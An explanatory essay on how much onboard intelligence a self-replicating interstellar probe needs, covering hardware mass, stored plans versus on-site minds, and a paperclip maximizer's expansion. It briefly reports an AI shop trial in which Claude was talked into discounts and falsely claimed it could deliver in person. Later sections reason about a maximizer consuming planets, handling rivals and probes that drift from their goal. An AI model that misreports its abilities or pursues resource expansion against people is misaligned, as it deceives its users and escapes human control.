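Launch energy depends far more on a probe's speed than on the mass of its computer. The energy needed to launch a 30-gram replicator and its fusion rocket at 80 per cent of light speed could instead launch a 600-tonne payload and its rocket at 10 per cent. Senders who want to cross one galaxy at a moderate speed can therefore use a heavy computer. Mass becomes a serious problem for senders trying to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach.

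Armstrong and Sandberg picked one speed for each kind of rocket and calculated how long it would take to launch probes at every reachable galaxy. They assumed that collectors around the Sun turn a third of its output into usable power, and that the launcher transfers half of that power to the probes.

| | Fission, 50% | Fusion, 80% | Antimatter, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of a probe with a 30 g replicator | 35 tonnes | 15 tonnes | 5 kg |
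| Galaxies within reach | 116 million | 762 million | 4.13 billion |
| Probes sent to each galaxy | 2 | 2 | 40 |
| Time to launch them all | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Time with a 500-tonne replicator | 938 years | 11,400 years | 4,390 years |
| Extra time for each extra kilogram | 16 hours | 8 days | 3 days |

The last row, which follows from the two above it, suggests that carrying a capable computer would be practical. One that weighed as much as a human brain would add about 630 tonnes to each fusion probe, but the whole launch would take only 12 days longer. A civilisation that can use the Sun's output for six hours could presumably continue for two weeks.

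These results depend heavily on the rockets, and a modest shortfall in engine performance matters more than a few kilograms of computer. Sandberg told Muehlhauser that launching the 500-tonne replicators would take a billion years if the fusion reactor were 45 per cent less efficient. The equation gives about half a billion years if the exhaust is 45 per cent slower, but only about a million if the fuel releases 45 per cent less energy.

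Other ways of braking could greatly reduce the energy needed to carry the extra kilogram. One is a magnetic sail, a superconducting loop whose field pushes against the thin gas between the stars. Sandberg cites a calculation that it could slow a probe from 99 per cent of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. For the most distant galaxies, Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a one-kilogram probe with no main rocket, because the expansion of space would do most of the braking.

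### Dust and the width of the probe

A larger computer may also make the probe wider, and so more likely to hit dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that an unshielded probe can survive an impact as energetic as a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits that hard. For one probe to get through, the senders have to launch about

R = exp(dAρ)

probes, where d is the distance, A is the area of the probe's front and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies, with a front of one square centimetre, R is about 31, which they round up to 40. Slower probes can survive larger grains and have less far to go, so two per galaxy are enough.

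A front of one square centimetre is very narrow. At the density of water, a five-kilogram probe with that front would be 50 metres long, and a 15-tonne fusion probe would be 150 kilometres long. If the fastest probe had a front of ten square centimetres instead, R would be 31¹⁰, or nearly 10¹⁵ probes per galaxy.

Anything much bigger than the 30-gram replicator therefore needs a shield. Armstrong and Sandberg "arbitrarily" assume that the 500-tonne replicator has one good enough to keep the losses the same. Sandberg later said an informal, unpublished analysis suggested that shields of atomically precise material would work well enough for travel between stars. Dust is much thicker inside galaxies than between them, so a fast probe may need a shield even on a shorter trip within a galaxy.

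### Hein's 260 tonnes

Hein started from the brain's computing power, which he took to be 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. An existing supercomputer, MareNostrum, managed 2.5 × 10¹⁰ of them per second for each kilogram of its mass. Hein assumed that computers would improve by a factor of 100,000 by 2050, which gives

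10²⁰ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ per kilogram) = 40,000 kilograms, or 40 tonnes.

The power supply was harder to estimate. Hein thought such a computer might use anything from one megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on future progress, and based his mass estimates on 100 megawatts. At that power, solar cells producing a kilowatt per kilogram would weigh 100 tonnes. Nearly all the power turns into heat, which a spacecraft can shed only by radiating it or ejecting material. Radiators that handle a kilowatt per kilogram add another 100 tonnes. With 20 tonnes for everything else, the total is 260 tonnes. The 2016 paper prints this as 260,000 tonnes, but Hein and Baxter give the correct figure.

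In this estimate, the power and cooling equipment weighs five times as much as the computer, so a more efficient computer would save mass mainly by using less electricity. Hein and Baxter suggest that the payload could shrink to about a kilogram by 2090 if computers keep improving at the assumed rate. It is doubtful that the trend will last that long, and the starting figure for the brain is also doubtful.

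### How much computing a brain does

Hein took 10²⁰ from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom for simulating a human brain in detail. The roadmap gives a wide range, from 10¹⁵ for a coarse model of the brain's networks to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules. In *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg described 4 × 10²⁰ as higher than most estimates collected in the roadmap. He also cited another collection of estimates, with a median of 10¹⁸.

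Landauer's principle sets a loose upper limit on how much computation a brain can do. Erasing a bit of information releases at least a minimum amount of heat, about 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature by Sandberg's calculation. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can perform at most 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Hein's figure is within a factor of 160 of that limit, which would make the brain a very efficient computer.

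Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. He gives most weight to a count of the signals that pass between neurons:

- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
- Each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
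- A computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal.

Multiplying these gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thinks the processes behind learning probably fit within the same range, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling add little. A second method, which scales up from computer models of the retina, gives 10¹² to 10²⁰. He concludes that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

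Recent work mostly uses figures near Carlsmith's. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts 10¹⁵, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and treats it as accurate to within a factor of ten. These figures are not independent confirmation, because nobody yet knows which details of a neuron's behaviour a model can leave out.

A machine might also need far less computing than a brain to do the same work. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old bridge: counting its bricks shows how many are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use fewer. Sandberg notes that one detailed model of a neuron takes about 1,200 operations per time step, while a simpler one that behaves similarly takes 13. He also notes that a computer can sort a list of 1,000 items in microseconds, while a person takes about an hour. A probe's AI doesn't need to recognise faces or hold a conversation,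 so it could leave out much of what a brain does.

### The same sum with 2026 hardware

We can now repeat Hein's calculation without guessing about 2050. NVIDIA sells a computer called the Vera Rubin NVL72, a single rack with 72 AI processors. It can perform up to 2.88 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The rack weighs about 1.8 tonnes and uses up to about 230 kilowatts (Philpot 2026, *NVIDIA Unveils the Vera Rubin NVL72*).

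For Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second, the steps are:

1. The share of a rack is 10¹⁵ ÷ (2.88 × 10¹⁷), or about 0.0035.
2. That share weighs 0.0035 × 1,800 kg, or 6.3 kg.
3. It uses 0.0035 × 230 kW, or 0.8 kW. At Hein's kilowatt per kilogram, the solar cells and the radiators weigh 0.8 kg each.
4. Hein's allowance for other equipment, half the mass of the computer, adds 3.1 kg.

The total is about 11 kilograms. The table repeats the sum for the other estimates.

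| Operations per second | Computer | Solar cells and radiators | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ (Carlsmith) | 6.3 kg | 1.6 kg | 3.1 kg | 11 kg |
| 10¹⁶ (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*) | 63 kg | 16 kg | 31 kg | 110 kg |
| 10¹⁷ (top of Carlsmith's main range) | 630 kg | 160 kg | 310 kg | 1.1 tonnes |
| 10¹⁸ (median that Sandberg cites) | 6.3 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes | 3.1 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
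| 10²⁰ (Hein) | 630 tonnes | 160 tonnes | 310 tonnes | 1,100 tonnes |

With Hein's own estimate for the brain, today's hardware would weigh about four times as much as he predicted for 2050 and use about 80 megawatts, close to the 100 he assumed. The choice of brain estimate changes the answer by a factor of 100,000, so progress in neuroscience could change it more than progress in chips.

The rack's speed also depends on the length of the numbers it works with. It is rated for 12.5 times as many operations on 4-bit numbers, but 120 times fewer on the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for precise simulations. AI programs usually work well with short numbers. The spacecraft computers that Hein surveyed were about 100 times less powerful for their mass than ordinary ones, partly because they have to withstand radiation. If that gap remained, the 6.3-kilogram computer would weigh 630 kilograms.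 Some mass could be saved, however, because NVIDIA did not design its rack to be light and a spacecraft could do without much of the frame.

### Memory may weigh more than arithmetic

These totals leave out memory, which could be a larger requirement than the rest. A mind needs to store what it knows where it can reach it quickly. One rack has 20.7 terabytes of fast memory attached to its AI processors and up to 54 terabytes of slower memory, or about 75 in all. Holding the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a human brain's connections would take 1.3 racks, which weigh 2.4 tonnes. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* allows ten times as much memory, which would take 24 tonnes of racks.

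Moving the data is nearly as demanding. If 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second and the computer has to read one byte for each, it must read 1,000 terabytes per second, about 70 per cent of what the fast memory in one rack can deliver. A full-speed copy of a human brain on 2026 hardware would therefore weigh at least a few tonnes, even if its arithmetic needed only six kilograms of chips.

An AI that isn't a copy of a brain may need much less. NVIDIA uses Kimi K2.5, a language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to measure the rack's performance. At four bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes, which would just fit into the fast memory of a two-processor module. That module is one thirty-sixth of the rack, or about 50 kilograms. Hardware of that mass could run a useful technical assistant, but nobody has shown that a model of this size could run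 a mine and a factory alone.

The senders could also save weight by running the mind more slowly. At a thousandth of a brain's speed, Carlsmith's estimate falls to 10¹² operations per second, which about six grams of the rack could perform. The memory could also be slower. Memory cards that hold a terabyte weigh less than half a gram, so 100 terabytes would weigh some tens of grams. Such a mind would nearly fit into Armstrong and Sandberg's replicator, but these weights don't include arms or a power supply.

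This mind would take 19 years to solve a problem that takes an engineer a week. At Barnard's Star, the probe could get an answer from its senders sooner, in 12 years. In the Andromeda galaxy, an answer would take 5.1 million years, so the probe would solve the problem much sooner itself. The mind would be too slow to deal with a leak or a fire, so the probe would also need a fast controller for emergencies.

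### Building a larger computer on arrival

Hein's probe would switch its AI off during the flight because there is no sunlight to power it, then switch it back on near the star, where solar cells work best. Barnard's Star gives off only about a 290th as much energy as the Sun, so the probe would have to orbit about 17 times closer to it than the Earth does to the Sun to collect the same power. Hein and Baxter add that switching the AI off may prevent some radiation damage, though cosmic rays could still destroy circuits.

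A computer in sleep mode uses less power but weighs just as much. To save weight, the probe has to carry the mind as data, without the hardware to run it. At the densities possible with DNA storage, 100 terabytes would weigh about a microgram. The replicator would land with a small controller, build a factory, make a large computer and load the stored mind into it. Hein allows for something like this when he describes probes that use local resources to increase their computing power.

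The delay depends on how fast the factory grows. If computers make up 2.2 per cent of the factory's mass, as in Freitas's and NASA's designs, a factory with a 1.8-tonne computer would weigh about 82 tonnes. A 30-gram replicator would have to double its mass 21 times to reach that size, which would take about 21 years at the pace of NASA's lunar factory or 1,100 years at Freitas's.

Before the larger mind can start, the small controller has to do all of the following without its help:

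- steer, brake and choose a body to land on
- set up the first power supply
- find ore and refine it, including silicon pure enough for chips
- make the machines that make the chips, and repair whatever breaks
- test the new computer and load the mind correctly

The last job is easy, because the controller can run sample problems and compare the results with stored answers. Making the chips is the hard part, as it is for a mind sent by radio. If an unknown impurity ruins the first chips, the mind that could have worked out why can't help, because it is still in storage.

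The plan reduces the mass of the computer but not the intelligence that the early work requires. If stored procedures and adaptive control are enough to build a working chip production line, the probe can launch with almost no mind. If the early work requires on-site design, the probe must carry a mind capable of design from the start, although it could be a slow one. That mind could move to a faster computer once the probe had built one. The senders might also pack enough finished chips for one modest computer and have the probe's factory make the rest.

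### The weight of the mine

The onboard mind may account for only a small part of the probe's mass. In his 1982 letter to Physics Today, Frank Drake granted that the computer of a self-replicating probe "could have insignificant mass". He thought the heavy part would be the mining and processing plant, along with the equipment for observing, manoeuvring and slowing down, and guessed the vehicle would weigh at least hundreds of tons. Tipler accepted a payload of about 1,000 tons, citing the Daedalus calculations, and disputed only the cost of launching it.

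Freitas's design supports Drake's view, since decision-making computers make up only about 2 per cent of the seed's mass. A 2.4-tonne computer with room for all the connections in a human brain would be about half a per cent of a 500-tonne replicator. If the plant really has to be that heavy, the senders would be foolish to limit the probe's intelligence, because leaving out the computer would save almost no mass.

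For a 30-gram replicator, the same computer would weigh 80,000 times as much as everything else. The computer would dominate the design only if engineers learned to shrink mines, refineries and chip factories to the size of a walnut while computers stayed near their present size. That seems unlikely, since anyone who could build a chip factory that small could probably build very small computers too.

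Intelligence might even make the plant lighter. Drake's plant is heavy partly because it has to handle many kinds of rock. A probe with stored procedures has to carry equipment, or instructions for building it, for every kind it might meet. One that can design on site could bring a few general tools, examine the rock, and build only the equipment that this rock requires. If that saved even 1 per cent of a 500-tonne plant, the saving would be 5 tonnes, about twice the mass of the 2.4-tonne computer.

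## A stored plan or a mind on site, when the goal is paperclips

A heavy probe could easily carry a capable computer, but its senders might not need one. Tipler put a machine as clever as a person on every probe. Armstrong and Sandberg modelled their replicator partly on the acorn, which has no mind. They disagree mostly about whether the senders do the designing before the probe leaves or a mind at the destination does it after the probe arrives.

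### Why Tipler assumed a human-level machine

In 1980 Tipler assumed that any species able to communicate between the stars would eventually build a universal constructor "with intelligence comparable to the human level". Williams (2023), in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, quotes the passage but leaves out Tipler's reason. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* includes the reason, which was that experts expected such a machine "within a century". Tipler therefore based the human level on a forecast of what computers would be able to do, rather than on how hard each of the probe's jobs would be.

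Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, repeats the forecast and describes what the probe would do on arrival. It would make several copies of itself from asteroids and send them on, then contact any intelligent beings in the system. If it found none, it would study the system and report home. *More Recent Developments* quotes Tipler's remark that a probe opens up a whole planetary system for "all sorts of otherwise-too-expensive projects". The online encyclopedia daviddarling.info describes a probe that builds a habitat and grows people in it from synthetic egg cells, using genomes stored in its memory. Robots would look after the first children.

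| Job | Purpose | Does copying require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Find asteroids, make copies and launch them | Copying | Yes |
| Talk to other intelligent beings | Contact | No |
| Study the system and report home | Science | Only as far as finding material |
| Carry out projects too expensive to do at home | Science or industry | No |
| Build a habitat and raise children | Settlement | No |

Talking to aliens and raising children clearly require something like a human mind. Tipler's case for human-level intelligence is much weaker for the task in the first row, the only one that every self-replicating probe has to do.

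Tipler had a good reason to choose a human-level machine for his argument. People already build factories and rockets, so a machine that could do whatever people do could build them too, and he could skip the details of mining and manufacturing. This shows that human-level intelligence would be enough, but leaves open whether something simpler would do.

In one of the 1982 letters to Physics Today, Jonathan Katz attacked Tipler but made an observation that seems to support him on this point. Katz noted that living things already include a million species of self-reproducing machines, and that only one of them can build rockets, radio telescopes and computers. This is good evidence that inventing a rocket takes intelligence, but weaker evidence that building one from a finished design does, because no other species has ever had the design or the equipment to follow it.

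### Building and designing

In symbols, Hein and Baxter's constructor Mₐ turns an instruction I into a machine M_b:

I + Mₐ → M_b.

Their designer M_c produces the instruction:

M_c → I.

A new machine needs both steps, but M_c and Mₐ can work in different places and different centuries. If the senders do all the designing, the probe only has to carry Mₐ and stored instructions.

Freitas and Merkle point out that the constructor does not have to understand those instructions. They also quote the engineer Eric Drexler, who observed that copying a longer set of instructions does not require a more complex machine. A sender could therefore make the plan as detailed as it liked without making the copier more complex.

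Bacteria work in roughly this way. Evolution produced their design, and a single cell carries it out without being able to design anything. Unlike evolution, a superintelligent sender could prepare the probe for conditions that none of its ancestors had met. But evolution tested its designs in the real world, while the sender would have to rely partly on simulations of places it had never visited.

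Bacteria also continue to evolve wherever they live. A population can become resistant to a new antibiotic within days, as random changes protect some cells and the rest die. So *on-site design*, the third grade of competence, does not always require a mind. Hein and Baxter suggest that a probe could use genetic algorithms, which vary programs at random and keep the ones that work best. A factory could similarly try random changes to a refining recipe in small test furnaces, while keeping its stored blueprint unchanged. Many samples would fail, but a factory with a whole asteroid to use would have material to spare. This method would work much less well for something like a chip line, in which hundreds of steps have to be right at once.

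Some authors take positions between a complete plan and a human-level mind. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually have AI "one way or another", and their possible routes include living cells programmed by humans and modified animal brains. Programmed cells would be at the level of *adaptive control*, and an animal brain could probably do somewhat more. Ellery's capable but limited AI also falls in between, but Ellery limits it to prevent a superintelligence from competing with its makers for resources, so the limit is not an estimate of how much intelligence the factory needs.

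### Counting the answers

How much can be planned in advance depends on how many problems need their own solutions. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe might meet any of 1,000 kinds of ore and 1,000 kinds of site, which differ in conditions such as gravity, temperature and sunlight, and that its machines can fail in 10,000 ways.

If ore, site and fault each affect the work separately, the sender needs 1,000 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 procedures. At 100,000 bits each, or a few pages of text, these take up 150 megabytes. If every combination needs its own procedure, the sender needs 1,000 × 1,000 × 10,000 = 10¹⁰, and the number rises steeply when several faults happen together. The table uses the average density of DNA storage and assumes the sender can work out and check a million answers per second.

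| Faults at the same time | Answers needed | Mass of the list in DNA | Time to prepare it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1 microgram | 3 hours |
| 2 | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 milligrams | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 18 grams | 5,300 years |
| 4 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 46 kilograms | 13 million years |

Time becomes a problem before weight does. A sender that used a star's energy for computing could produce far more than a million answers a second, but each extra fault multiplies the work by a few thousand.

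The alternative is to send a program that works out answers when it needs them. If the program takes up P bits and each stored answer takes up a bits, the program is the shorter of the two whenever the number of answers is greater than

N = P/a.

A language model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 4 × 10¹² bits, so the threshold is 40 million answers. For a copy of a human brain's connections, which takes up 100 terabytes, the threshold is eight billion answers. The list of 12,000 separate procedures is thousands of times shorter than either program, but the list of every combination is longer than both, even if it covers only one fault at a time.

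A problem-solver also saves work because it solves only the problems that occur. Under the earlier repair assumptions, Freitas's factory might meet about ten unforeseen faults in 1,000 years. To be sure of having those ten answers, a sender might have to prepare 10¹⁷ others that the factory would never use.

Chess programmers have tried both methods. They have stored the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion positions, in tables of about 18 terabytes. Nobody could do this for the whole game, which has roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions. Yet Stockfish, a chess program, takes up about a hundred megabytes and plays better than any human from any position.

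Stockfish can only play chess. So when a list gets too long, a program that solves only one kind of problem can replace it, and that program need not resemble a person. A probe might carry one program for planning repairs, another for designing refineries and a third for scheduling. Stockfish has the exact rules of chess built in. A program for designing refineries would have the laws of chemistry built in, but if an unknown impurity was ruining a catalyst, it would first need experiments to identify the impurity.

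### AI agents left to work alone

AI systems have recently begun to do long design jobs with little supervision. In February 2026 Anthropic described an experiment in which 16 copies of its model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. They worked for about two weeks without internet access and produced 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system. A researcher set the goal and built the tests, but did not tell the copies how to design the compiler. They did that on site, although Claude had presumably learned a lot about existing compilers in training.

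The tests mattered a great deal because they let the agents find out within minutes whether a change had worked, and a mistake only wasted time. Even so, as the program grew, new features and repairs often broke parts that had worked before.

Another experiment that month was closer to refinery work. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the model GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next ones. The new mixtures cut the cost of producing the protein by 40 per cent. People still loaded the chemicals and supervised the equipment.

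In an earlier trial, in 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, and the shop lost money. Customers talked Claude into giving discounts and free goods, and for about a day it claimed that it could deliver orders in person. A probe mining an asteroid wouldn't have customers to manipulate it, but if it began to believe something false, nobody would be there to notice.

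Models have improved quickly since these trials, so the trials show the least that AI can now do. But they were very short compared with the life of a factory. A thousand years contains about 26,000 two-week periods. If an agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of making a fatal mistake in each period, its chance of lasting 1,000 years would be about one in 200 billion. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to cut the risk per period to about one in 250,000. Backups and independent checks could help a good deal. A faster factory would need them less, since an agent with the original risk would have a 44 per cent chance of getting through a 31-year job.

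The trials therefore weaken one argument for a stored plan, that machines cannot design things by themselves. They give much less support to the idea that a machine could keep its judgement for centuries.

### What a paperclip maximizer would leave out

A paperclip maximizer would have no use for most of what Tipler wanted from his probes. The next table sorts the jobs that Tipler, Hein and Baxter, and others have proposed for interstellar probes, and adds two that matter to a maximizer.

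| Job | For a paperclip maximizer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pure science | Dropped | Knowledge is useful only if it leads to more paperclips |
| Conversation and translation | Mostly dropped | Talking might occasionally help to obtain material |
| Habitats and colonists | Dropped | They use material without producing paperclips |
| Protecting alien planets from contamination | Dropped | The planets are raw material |
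| Recognising objects and choosing sites | Kept | The probe still has to land and mine |
| Refining, construction and testing | Enlarged | The maximizer wants to use every planet, not just one asteroid |
| Keeping the goal unchanged | Enlarged | One faulty probe could have billions of descendants |
| Dealing with rivals | Kept, and possibly enlarged | Anyone else who uses the material reduces the number of paperclips |

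The dropped jobs include nearly all those that most obviously require *general intelligence*, the fourth grade. Dropping the colonists also makes the remaining engineering easier. Hein and Baxter expect a probe that builds habitats to need very high reliability, because a failure could kill the inhabitants. A furnace explosion on an uninhabited moon would destroy some of the maximizer's equipment but kill no one.

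But the jobs that remain can still be complicated even though the goal is simple, because the means depend on the rock, the distance and the equipment. The object of chess takes one sentence to explain, but people have studied how to achieve it for centuries. Bostrom has argued that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same things along the way, such as resources, better technology and their own survival. A paperclip maximizer would need nearly all of Freitas's factory before it could make its first paperclip at another star. The last step is easy by comparison, since the American inventor William Middlebrook patented a machine for bending wire into paperclips in 1899.

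The maximizer's goal also removes a reason to stop, because the trillionth planet is worth as much to it as the first. Williams describes an argument by the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom that advanced AIs may not fill the galaxy, because each extra load of material would benefit them less than the one before. That may be true of an AI that wants comfort or safety. Ivliev expects rational machines to spread slowly and quietly to preserve life and knowledge, with their senders able to shut down any site. A maximizer might want the same control over its probes, but preserving things would not satisfy it. Tipler's prediction that intelligent life will eventually take apart planets and stars like "a horde of locusts" is closer to what a maximizer would do.

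Rivals would be the strongest reason to have a mind on site. Ellery considers a galaxy in which several civilisations explore quietly with self-replicating probes until competition for material leads to war. Unlike the rock a probe mines, an intelligent opponent would change its behaviour to defeat a stored plan, so a sender could prepare for many strategies and still lose to one it had not thought of. No one has found any sign of such opponents, though, and Tipler thinks there are none in our part of the universe. If he is right, a maximizer could treat rivals as a rare emergency.

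### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg give a detailed example of the work that a maximizer would want to enlarge. They calculate how long it would take to dismantle the planet Mercury and turn half of it into solar collectors around the Sun. They assume that:

- the work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury
- the collectors turn a third of the sunlight they receive into power that reaches the planet
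- a tenth of that power throws material into space, at nine megajoules per kilogram
- each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbits

At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight. A third of that reaches the planet as useful power. A tenth of the useful power, 300 million watts, is enough to lift 33 kilograms into space every second, or about a million tonnes a year. A square kilometre of new collectors takes 7,800 tonnes of the planet, half of which ends up as waste or other equipment. So one square kilometre of collectors can supply the material for about 135 more square kilometres every year.

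Those collectors start work five years later and supply the material for many more. Power therefore rises in five-year steps that gradually merge into a smooth exponential curve. On these assumptions, the planet is gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

The finished collectors have a total area of about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres. If each one covered a square kilometre, the factory would have made the same object 42 million billion times. Despite the enormous amount of work, this might require no more design than making a few hundred collectors.

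Conditions would change as the work went on. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the core contains more iron than the crust, that hot material from the core may need cooling, and that later collectors are harder to place because so many are already in orbit. The designers could work out all of these in advance. Steering the collectors to avoid collisions would take a huge amount of calculation, but it would still be adaptive control because the same laws of motion would apply to every collector.

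"Eternity in Six Hours" concludes that "the details turn out to be not all that important", provided that each round of collectors can power the next. That is right about the speed of the work. If the five-year delay became ten, the job would still be quick by astronomical standards. It is less convincing as a claim about intelligence, because the calculation begins with the first square kilometre of panels already working. A probe arriving at another star would first have to build those panels from unfamiliar rock, along with the mines, refineries and launchers. Most of the difficult thinking would probably come at that stage, when the factory was smallest.

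A paperclip maximizer could also practise in the solar system before launching its main wave of probes, an opportunity that human senders might lack. It would want to turn the whole solar system into paperclips anyway, so it would mine rocky planets such as Mercury, icy moons, metal asteroids and comets, with its full intelligence only minutes or hours away by radio. It could add every solution to the probes' blueprint. This would delay the launch, but the blueprint would then draw on experience with thousands of different bodies.

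### The case for little thought and the case for much

Armstrong and Sandberg make the best case that the expansion needs little thought on site. They assume that people will eventually be able to copy nature, where bacteria and acorns reproduce without thinking, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Once a factory can build another factory, the size of the job stops mattering, because the factories supply their own labour. Given Drexler's point about long instructions and the maximizer's chance to practise at home, a probe could arrive with a tested procedure for nearly everything it had to do. The maximizer could also send several probes to each target and ignore the failures.

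Under the second assumption, an automated task may still need a clever machine, since Armstrong and Sandberg expect people to automate more tasks partly because of "advances in AI". A factory would still be fully automated if an AI engineer solved new problems there every day.

Hein and Baxter make the best case that a probe would need a lot of intelligence. They argue that complex systems produce unexpected effects, and that dealing with these takes "improvisation and creativity". They think near-term technology could probably mine material and build simple trusses, though doing so in a largely unknown environment would be much harder. Building space colonies or altering planets would require a broad range of abilities at or above the human level, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts.

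A paperclip maximizer would not build colonies, but it would have to build chip factories, which are also complicated, and a trace of the wrong element can ruin the chips. Hein and Baxter's argument therefore applies to at least part of its work. It applies less to the rest, since building a billion factories that turn iron into wire does not make each one more complicated.

The two cases are strongest at different stages. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate growth after the factory works, whereas Hein and Baxter's argument concerns getting it to work in a new place. Which matters more depends on how often a new planetary system presents a problem the maximizer could not have met in our own. Ellery's evidence that rocks are much the same everywhere suggests that such problems would be uncommon, but one is enough to stop a factory if it affects something essential.

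### How many minds there would be

A maximizer would probably give each probe more than the minimum intelligence it needed, because the minimum might leave paperclips unmade. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so half of Mercury would make about 1.7 × 10²⁶ of them. The 2.4-tonne computer with room for a human brain's connections weighs as much as 2.4 million paperclips. If a stored plan worked at all but one in a million planets like Mercury, and a mind could rescue the one failure, the mind would save an average of 1.7 × 10²⁰ paperclips per planet. That is about 70 trillion times as many as the computer's material would make. The factory could build the computer after landing, so the probe would not have to carry it.

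On these figures, a maximizer would put a capable mind at nearly every site, even if almost none of the sites needed one. The only objection is that the mind might do harm. In his letter to Physics Today, Benford warned that self-reproducing machines could malfunction and "change their motivations". Tipler answers this kind of worry by saying that intelligent probes would be our "mind children", and that we cannot know what our biological descendants will be like either. Human parents may be able to accept that uncertainty, but a paperclip maximizer could not, because probes that pursued a different goal would be worse for it than no probes.

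This risk is hard to remove. Hein and Baxter use Löb's theorem, a result about what a logical system can prove about its own proofs, to argue that an AI cannot in general prove that a more powerful one is safe. Their example is a probe that meets an alien AI, but they note that an AI faces a similar difficulty when it reasons about improved versions of itself. The maximizer could reduce the danger by sending exact copies of a mind it already trusted and preventing them from changing themselves. It could also follow Ellery and send AIs that were good at engineering and little else. A simple controller carries less of this risk because it cannot form its own plans, but it could still keep doing the wrong thing.

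Adding up the computing across all sites would give a misleading idea of how much thinking the machines do. Each collector made from Mercury would need some computing to stay in position. Suppose each had a processor like a phone's, which can do about 10¹² operations a second. Using Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain, the collectors together could do as much arithmetic as 42 trillion brains, but none of them could solve an unfamiliar problem.

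One mind at each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars would make more than twice as many minds as there have ever been people, a number demographers put at about 117 billion. If a typical site had as much usable material as half of Mercury, the minds' computers would use only about one part in 10²⁰ of it, leaving nearly all of it to become paperclips.

Far fewer of these minds would need to run at once. If each site had ten problems in 1,000 years that its stored procedures could not solve, and each took a month to work out, its mind would run for less than a thousandth of the time. About 200 million minds would then be running across the galaxy at any moment. Once a site had no more material to process, the maximizer would have little reason to keep the mind there, since it could turn some of the computer's metal into more paperclips.
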